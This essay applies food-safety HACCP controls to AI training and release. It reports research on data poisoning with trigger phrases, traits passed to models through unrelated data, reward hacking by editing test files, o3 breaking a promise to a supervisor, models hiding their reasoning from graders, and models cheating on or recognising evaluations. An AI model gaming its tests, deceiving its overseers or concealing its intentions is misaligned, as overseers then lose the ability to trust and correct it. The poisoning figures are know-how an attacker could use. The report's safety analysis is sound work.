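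When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the data, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A stricter filtering threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model loses some general ability as a result.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning. They speculate that dangerous science depends on precise facts found in few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. If they are right, filtering is a poor control for harmful behaviour in general.

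### What can bring the knowledge back?

Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing material is equivalent to contamination after the control point. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by later training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge.

This resistance looks much weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter takes less than $100 of computing. They restored their own largest protein model for between $47 and $79. Both figures assume that the attacker already has the right data.

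A filter protects best when the removed material is scarce, and the computing cost of undoing it is a minor obstacle. Protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker can download what the developer left out. Good text on biological threats is harder to assemble. The set of documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost its creators over $200,000 to produce, and really dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

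A model can also use dangerous information that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed. The danger is limited, since a person who can find the passage could read it unaided. But a model that reasons well might combine several passages in ways a novice couldn't, and simple questions about one abstract don't test for that.

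### Filtering in released models

Companies already filter training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the language models trained on filtered data. In biology, Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

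The public can't judge how well most of these controls work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. In HACCP terms, these developers reported a control but published neither its critical limit nor its validation.

### Why a percentage limit fails against poisoned data

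Data poisoning means planting documents in a training set to change how a model behaves. The change may appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Food standards often limit contamination as a proportion, such as bacteria per gram. A similar limit would fail for training data because the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly the same as the training set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to teach the model a harmless behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times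 as much clean data as the smallest.

Suppose a developer allows poisoned text to make up at most 0.001% of the training data. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the limit works out as follows:

| Model | Training data | 250 documents as a share | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

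The limit protects the small model because it allows only 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the large model, it allows six times the number that succeeded. A limit per gram of food also limits the dose because a person eats one serving at a time, but a model trains on the whole dataset, so its dose is the total number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text.

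A limit on the number of poisoned documents would fit the evidence better, but a developer has no way to monitor it. Sampling is impractical. If 250 of the roughly 410 million documents in the main dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used were poisoned, a reader would have to check nearly five million at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Software can scan every document, as a metal detector scans every package, but it finds only what it is designed to recognise. It can easily spot gibberish, but text that teaches a subtler behaviour may look ordinary.

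The figure of 250 poisoned documents isn't a safety threshold either. It applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours might need more documents. They also didn't test whether the effect survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour, but the rate depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in. Training on clean data is therefore a possible remedy, but no one yet knows how much would be enough.

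### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and described the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. In some cases, the copy then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

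Inspecting the content probably wouldn't catch this. The researchers had already applied a stricter filter than any developer could use on ordinary text, and the preference still got through.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. In one test, training raised the share of a model's answers that named wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share was only 13% or 20% when the researchers changed the standing instructions before the question. The effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It never appeared in Llama 3.1.

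This is good evidence that subliminal learning is not a general property of training on another model's output, but it doesn't rule the hazard out. Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose, so Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the cause. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands in small models. Developers of frontier models train on much text written by earlier models, often from the same family, and it would be unwise to assume that only harmless preferences can be passed on this way.

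### Tracing where data came from

When a plant can't detect or destroy a hazard in an ingredient, it has to rely on the supplier. The equivalent for training data is provenance, a record of where each part of the dataset came from and what has happened to it since. For text from a website, the record could include the address, the date of copying and the version of the filter applied. For text that a model wrote, it could include which model wrote it and what instructions that model was given. These details about the model are the most useful defence against subliminal learning, because inspecting the numbers a model wrote reveals nothing about that model.

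Software can also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the contents. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the developer collected, but not that it was clean when it arrived, just as an intact seal on a sack of milk powder doesn't rule out spores inside.

Reputable sources aren't necessarily safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That is over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, adds that anyone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A formula maker can audit its dairy, but most people who write on the web have no contract with an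 AI developer and no reason to answer its questions.

Paid suppliers are easier to control. A developer can require contractors to disclose whether they used a model to write their answers, and can check a sample. But if a dataset broker keeps incomplete records, a developer might not find out that it received a batch already known to be bad. The FDA similarly failed to find Nara because the milk supplier's customer list was incomplete.

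Provenance records would also make a recall possible. If a batch of data turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use good records to identify every model trained on it, but can't remove the batch from a model's weights. The surest correction is to go back to a checkpoint saved before the batch entered training and repeat all the training after it, which could be extremely expensive for a frontier model. If the poisoned documents are spread through the whole dataset, there may be no clean checkpoint worth going back to.

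### Which data hazards have a limit?

Limits on hazardous training data are easiest to measure when the hazardous items are reliably labeled. Protein databases record which sequences come from viruses, so a developer can set a limit of zero viral entries and an auditor can check it. Meeting this limit does not establish how dangerous the resulting model is. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet converts a protein model's test scores into a level of biological risk.

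Filtering usefully reduces dangerous knowledge in ordinary text, but it has no validated limit. It passes Codex's questions for finding a CCP, with reservations. General good practice won't control the hazard, filtering is a specific control for it, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, no later step removes the knowledge as durably. It is less clear whether filtering reduces the hazard to an acceptable level, which is the final question. A developer can require that no document scoring above 0.0105 enters the dataset, and software can enforce and record that for every document. But O'Brien and colleagues chose that figure because it removed about 5% of one dataset, not because they had shown that a model trained on the rest would be safe. The original *Salmonella* standard for chicken had the same weakness.

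Poisoned documents and hidden traits have no measurable limit, and no one has shown a reliable way to reduce them. The remaining Codex remedy is to change the product or the process. This is feasible for hidden traits, because a developer could refuse to train on text from any model it hasn't tested or can't identify. Poisoning is harder to avoid, because a developer would have to give up most of the public web or find a later step that removes what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

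## Can hazards be controlled during post-training and fine-tuning?

If poisoned documents get past a filter, the next chance to deal with them is post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. Post-training suppresses much bad behaviour but also introduces some, so a HACCP team would have to treat it as both a possible control and a source of hazards.

### How rewards create a hazard

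As examples for study, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. It rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), regardless of how the model reached it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models learned to get the reward by changing the test files.

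This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A model can learn to do this without any training document recommending it, as long as it occasionally does it by chance. Suppose a model changes the tests in one attempt in 1,000, and each round of training raises the odds of this by 10% because those attempts score well. After 50 rounds the model changes the tests in about 10% of attempts, and after 100 rounds in about 93%. Real training is less regular, but a habit can stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly.

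A model could pass an inspection just before reward training and still finish that training with a fully developed hazard. Geodesic, a research group, calls the model's state at this point its "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). An inspector would have to read about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a habit that appears in one of every 1,000. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that a planted behaviour with a success rate of at most 0.2% before ordinary reward training reached 40–98% afterwards on inputs like those used in training.

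Some traits spread even though the scoring never rewards them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait that is visible in a model's answers, it reduces to:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. The weight ω is the factor by which one training update changes an answer's probability. The trait becomes more common if the update tends to raise the probability of answers that show it.

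Suppose half of a model's answers to arithmetic questions are right, and an update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.1 and each wrong answer by 0.9. If 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with a suggestion from the user, the update raises the model's overall rate of agreement from 60% to 62% (0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 40%). The rate would not have changed if right and wrong answers had agreed with the user equally often.

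Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a user's suggested answer attached, and rewarded only correct answers, not agreement with the user. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The likely reason is that a model this small is poor at arithmetic, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options.

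### From one bad habit to many

Changing a test file is a problem in itself, but what else a model learns along with it is a larger worry. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that training a model on overt reward hacking made it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in its training. The model had learned to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from completing the task.

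Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect, which they called emergent misalignment, when training models on examples. As OpenAI describes it, training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others. OpenAI's researchers then looked for the cause inside a model and found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when the misbehaviour appeared. They could make the model behave better by weakening this pattern, or worse by strengthening it.

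MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, have tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that the exploit is acceptable in this setting. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat learns only the exploit, whereas cheating against instructions also teaches it to disregard them. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

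Training a model to behave well in some situations may also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a dataset of realistic situations in fields such as health, education and law, each designed to test a trait such as honesty or openness to correction under pressure. They used rewards to train a model on a small amount of this data alongside its ordinary training, and OpenAI reports evidence that the benefits extended beyond the situations in the dataset. This would help a developer who can't list every way a model might misbehave, but it adds another scoring system that a model could learn to exploit.

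Codex's remedy of changing the process works well for a known exploit. For example, a developer can make the test files read-only and use software to confirm for every attempt that they are unchanged. This gives a measurable limit of zero changed files, but it covers only one exploit, and the next may use a flaw that no one has noticed.

Developers also cannot calculate how much reward hacking is tolerable. A canner can calculate how many spores survive three minutes of heat, but no comparable figure links the amount of reward hacking in training to misbehaviour elsewhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) starts from the premise that researchers lack a principled understanding of how training history determines behaviour in new settings. The study covered more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents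 in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### The task or the grade?

A model that does what its developer intends behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing OpenAI's grader as rewarding one thing and another authority as preferring the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed. If each copy then does what the grader rewards according to its documents, the model is following the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

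They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
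|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report, and in a larger experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, whether the documents set the grader against the developer, the users or a fictional European law. When the documents instead set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less during training, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

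The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was also weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and found no effect. Olmo's reward training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the measurement may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

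### Is there a thermometer for training?

The thermometer on a canning retort is useful because it gives an immediate reading and because experiments have established how temperature affects the survival of spores. Several measurements of a model in training are also available more or less immediately, but experiments have not yet established how any of them relates to the hazards being controlled.

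Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in their measure during training could be an early warning of reward hacking, but taking the measurement would be slow. For the coding-style experiment, they fine-tuned 36 copies of the model at each checkpoint. If each copy trained on about 20 million tokens, as in their standard recipe, each measurement would require some 720 million tokens of training, plus testing. In HACCP terms, this is closer to a laboratory culture than to a thermometer reading, so it is better suited to verification than to monitoring.

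Setting a limit would also be hard. On one set of short coding tasks, the measure averaged 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that Redwood Research had trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Any fixed limit low enough to catch the Kimi model trained to hack would also reject the original gpt-oss-120b. Part of the gap between the two models may come from using documents about OpenAI on another company's model. A developer might do better watching for change within a single run, as Højmark and colleagues propose, but would still have to decide how much change is too much.

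The Price equation gives a faster reading. After each update, a developer can score a sample of answers for a trait, then compare the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model assign to them to estimate how much the trait changed. In the arithmetic experiment, the running total of these estimates closely matched the change that Soubki and colleagues measured directly. The calculation needs the updated model, so it can only measure a change after it happens, but a developer could still discard an update that moved a trait too far. It also has the same weakness that let botulism into infant formula, because it covers only traits that someone has thought to score.

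A measurement that identified the cause of a change would be more useful, because it would help developers choose a corrective action. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of trying to correct the trait directly.

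One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking is more likely to prevail when the tasks in reward training are more diverse, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. A developer could record and limit this variety, but a general-purpose model needs varied training, so a strict limit would probably make it less capable.

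Measurements of a model's internal activity are the closest equivalent to a thermometer reading. One example is OpenAI's pattern for emergent misalignment. Anthropic also monitored internal activity while training Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues report that this monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such a probe can give a reading for each episode.

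However, Soubki and colleagues point out that as training changes the weights, a model may come to represent the same trait by a different internal pattern, which an old probe would not measure correctly. They avoided this in their experiment by training only the layers above the one they probed, but a developer training a whole frontier model can't do that. The developer would need to recalibrate the probe throughout the run and avoid rewarding the model for a low reading, because that could teach the model to hide the pattern without losing the trait.

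### A deviation that went unnoticed

One condition of reward training, whether the grader sees the model's reasoning, has a clear limit. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can reveal that a model intends to cheat. But if the grader sees the reasoning and penalizes such admissions, the model may learn to cheat without admitting it. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence should therefore keep it out of the grader's input in every episode.

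Anthropic has disclosed breaking this rule more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases from the company's published safety documents. In the largest, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader's comment below the article quotes a statement that the error was confined to tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of scientific and technical problems. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

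The 8% error lasted through the training of several models before anyone noticed it, although it would have been easy to find. If an inspector reads the grader's exact input for 100 random episodes, the chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or over 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affects one episode in 10,000, the same inspection has a 1% chance of finding a faulty episode, and the inspector would have to read about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance.

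Redwood Research suggests an automated check to replace reading episodes by hand. Software changes the reasoning in an episode, leaves everything else the same, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader must have access to the reasoning. A developer could run this check on every new set of tasks before training starts. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even ten times the effort would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

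The same article speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the cause was a gap in prerequisite programmes. HACCP requires a plant to correct a deviation and find its cause. Redwood Research argues that the smaller Opus 4.6 error should already have prompted Anthropic to rework its process.

Under HACCP, someone competent would also have to decide what to do with the affected models. The article mentions no retraining. Keeping the models in use is defensible if their safety case doesn't depend on their reasoning, and Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report relied on it very little. A processing authority can clear a suspect batch of cans on similar grounds. But if the models stay in use, nobody should cite their innocent-looking reasoning as evidence of safety. The decision should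 also cover later models, because a developer may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could pass on a tendency to conceal.

Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. An appendix to the article argues that Anthropic's models probably reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these errors aren't the main reason. The models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which the grader has to see, and what they learn there may carry over to their private reasoning. A HACCP plan could include the rule as a critical limit, but validating it would require evidence that models trained under it keep revealing their intentions.

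### Roll back or patch?

A canner that finds an underheated batch can often cook it again. Similarly, a developer with a faulty model can roll back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training, or patch the finished model with further training.

How much training a developer must repeat after rolling back depends on when the fault began. The small Opus 4.6 error came mostly near the end of training, so rolling back to a suitable checkpoint would have left little to repeat. If faulty tasks are mixed into a run from the start, the developer has to redo all the reward training. In either case, the developer needs records of which tasks entered training and when, and checkpoints frequent enough to limit the loss, as frequent temperature readings do in a cannery.

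Patching is cheaper, and AI agents are getting better at devising patches. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on small open models, and used the scores to improve their proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten failures without degrading the models' other abilities. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

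Though good for a repair, these results are modest for a control. If the score counts failures, closing 85% of the gap leaves 15% of them. That is a reduction of about 0.8 log (one log is a tenfold reduction), compared with 12 log or more in canning.

A patch may also remove the symptom and leave the cause. If a model is following its grader, training it against a particular bad behaviour may only teach it that the grader objects to that behaviour. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training meant to improve a model's behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Maple Leaf Foods made a similar mistake with its slicers.

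Testing a patch on withheld benchmarks, as Anthropic did, is sensible because a patch that works only on familiar tests will often fail on withheld ones. But this can't help with a failure that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could convince researchers that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. A HACCP plan could reasonably allow patches for faults with a known cause and a good test, and require a rollback when the cause is unknown.

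### After the customer's fine-tuning

Many customers fine-tune a model on their own data after all the controls described so far have been applied. They can do damage without meaning to. For example, fine-tuning a model on a large body of old code full of security flaws comes close to repeating the emergent misalignment experiment. A filter for dangerous content would probably pass that code because it looks like ordinary work. A limit on the percentage of flawed examples would need to be based on experiments, and the results on poisoned documents suggest that a percentage may be the wrong kind of limit.

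The o3 experiment shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour indirectly. The fictional documents described what various authorities preferred and never showed a model behaving in any particular way. Yet the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on one version of the documents and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on the other. Both versions made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because honesty came up so often in the documents. Fine-tuning improved the early checkpoint's behaviour, but a developer's earlier measurements would still have been wrong about the fine-tuned model.

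A safeguard may, however, survive light fine-tuning that isn't intended to remove it. When Højmark and colleagues tried to train gpt-oss-120b to put users' wishes first, early versions often went back to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests, as OpenAI had trained the original to do. Someone who keeps fine-tuning may still remove the safeguard, just as a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undo unlearning.

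A developer's options depend on how it supplies the model. If customers fine-tune on the developer's computers, the developer can inspect their data, test the altered model, and withhold it until it passes. A fine-tuned model is a new product, like a canned food with a changed recipe, and the original model's test results don't cover it. Repeating every test for every customer would be expensive, so a developer might run a short set of tests on all altered models and the full set on those whose scores or internal patterns differ from the original's.

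If the developer publishes the weights, it has no such step. Anyone can then fine-tune the model on a private computer, just as a home cook can undercook a chicken, and the developer never learns the result. The developer's last control is the decision to publish, so any test before publication has to include fine-tuning the model as a determined customer might.

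## Can release tests and deployment safeguards serve as control points?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests the finished product and decides whether it is safe enough. The space-food team invented HACCP to avoid relying on finished-product tests, but some of these tests, such as passing every package through a metal detector, make good control points. A release test for a model could also be a good control point if the developer knew which results were unacceptable and could measure them reliably.

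### What capability thresholds measure

Frontier developers base release decisions on published policies called safety frameworks. The current versions include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last revised in April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

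Most thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. One Anthropic threshold describes a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

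Neither threshold includes a specific test or score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its original policy was more exact, but in October 2024 the company stopped using evaluations fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and because its best tests kept changing. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold because it thought the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise figure.

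Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest to a numerical limit. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automating AI research doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' normal progress takes one. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would mean improving 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

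| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical levels of dangerous capability | Critical capability levels, with "tracked" levels added in some domains in April 2026 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google, largely by internal judgement |
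| What follows | Stronger safeguards and published risk analysis, with a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Additional safeguards |

Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level and deciding explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

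### Crossing a threshold doesn't stop a release

A canner can't ship a batch that breaches a critical limit. When a model crosses a capability threshold, by contrast, the developer concludes that a hazard has become significant and needs a control, which is part of the hazard analysis in HACCP.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reward training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the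 Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

Twenty-seven days after the first warning, OpenAI publicly released the first model to cross its highest threshold. The release was consistent with the company's framework, which allows release once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. To serve as a critical limit, this standard would need a measurable definition of "sufficiently".

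It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and points out that, according to a document dated the previous day, Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research that produced it is already finished.

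*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. A canner could act on a reading that close to a limit because it knows how accurate its thermometer is. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the underlying evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had already reported in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

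What must happen next is also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own because, if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

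That may be true, but it means the threshold can't work as a critical limit. A canner can't ship underheated cans just because a competitor does. But the canner's competitors are held to the same rule by a regulator, and AI developers mostly lack such a regulator.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In a commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic revised the wording of its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, saying it had proved difficult to put into practice. It declared the threshold met in November, so the revisions weren't a way to avoid that conclusion. Still, a food plant needs scientific evidence to change a critical limit, and no comparable requirement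 applies to a developer revising a threshold.

### Pairing a risk with a control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) contains the closest published equivalent to a critical limit. It proposes that a developer first decide how much risk it will tolerate and then set thresholds on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of attacks they stop. If the risk indicator reaches a threshold, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one.

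How effective safeguards need to be depends on the results of the release tests. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a serious cyberattack, and tests suggest that 20% of them would succeed without safeguards. If the company will tolerate two successful attacks a year, its safeguards must stop 99% of those 200 attacks. If a more capable model raises the success rate to 60%, the same safeguards would let through six attacks, and the company would need to stop 598 out of 600, or about 99.7%, to stay within its limit.

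In HACCP terms, the risk indicator shows that the hazard is significant, and the required level of control is the critical limit. Pairing the two improves on a capability threshold alone because it defines what the safeguards have to achieve. It also lets a company keep its risk tolerance constant as models become more capable.

Trustworthy numbers for the rule are hard to find. Nobody has measured how a score on a hacking test relates to the number of successful attacks, and the number of people who will attempt an attack is a guess. A developer could still use the method with rough estimates and a large margin if it published the estimates so that others could dispute them.

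### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A limit works only if the measurement is accurate, and models can distort the tests used to measure them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model can look more capable than it is by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of completing the task. For release decisions, overestimating capability is safer than underestimating it, but the cheating is worrying in its own right.

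A model that recognises a test could cause the opposite mistake by behaving better than it would with real users or by hiding an ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, but less well than people. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

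A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently during it, but if it does, running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference. Unannounced inspections address a similar problem in food plants. A developer can make tests more realistic and compare the results with samples of real use. It can also look for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity, though these measurements need their own validation.

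In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tested how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. It shows the value and the limits of measuring a finished product.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
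| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large help customers choose a model. A developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves, since Google made both the third-best and the worst model in the table.

But no one has established what cheating rate is acceptable. An average can also hide a serious problem. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would get a much worse model than the average suggests. And a high rate shows that something went wrong but not which training step caused it, so the developer can't use it to choose a specific corrective action. Gray Swan's figures are therefore better suited to verifying that earlier controls worked than to replacing them.

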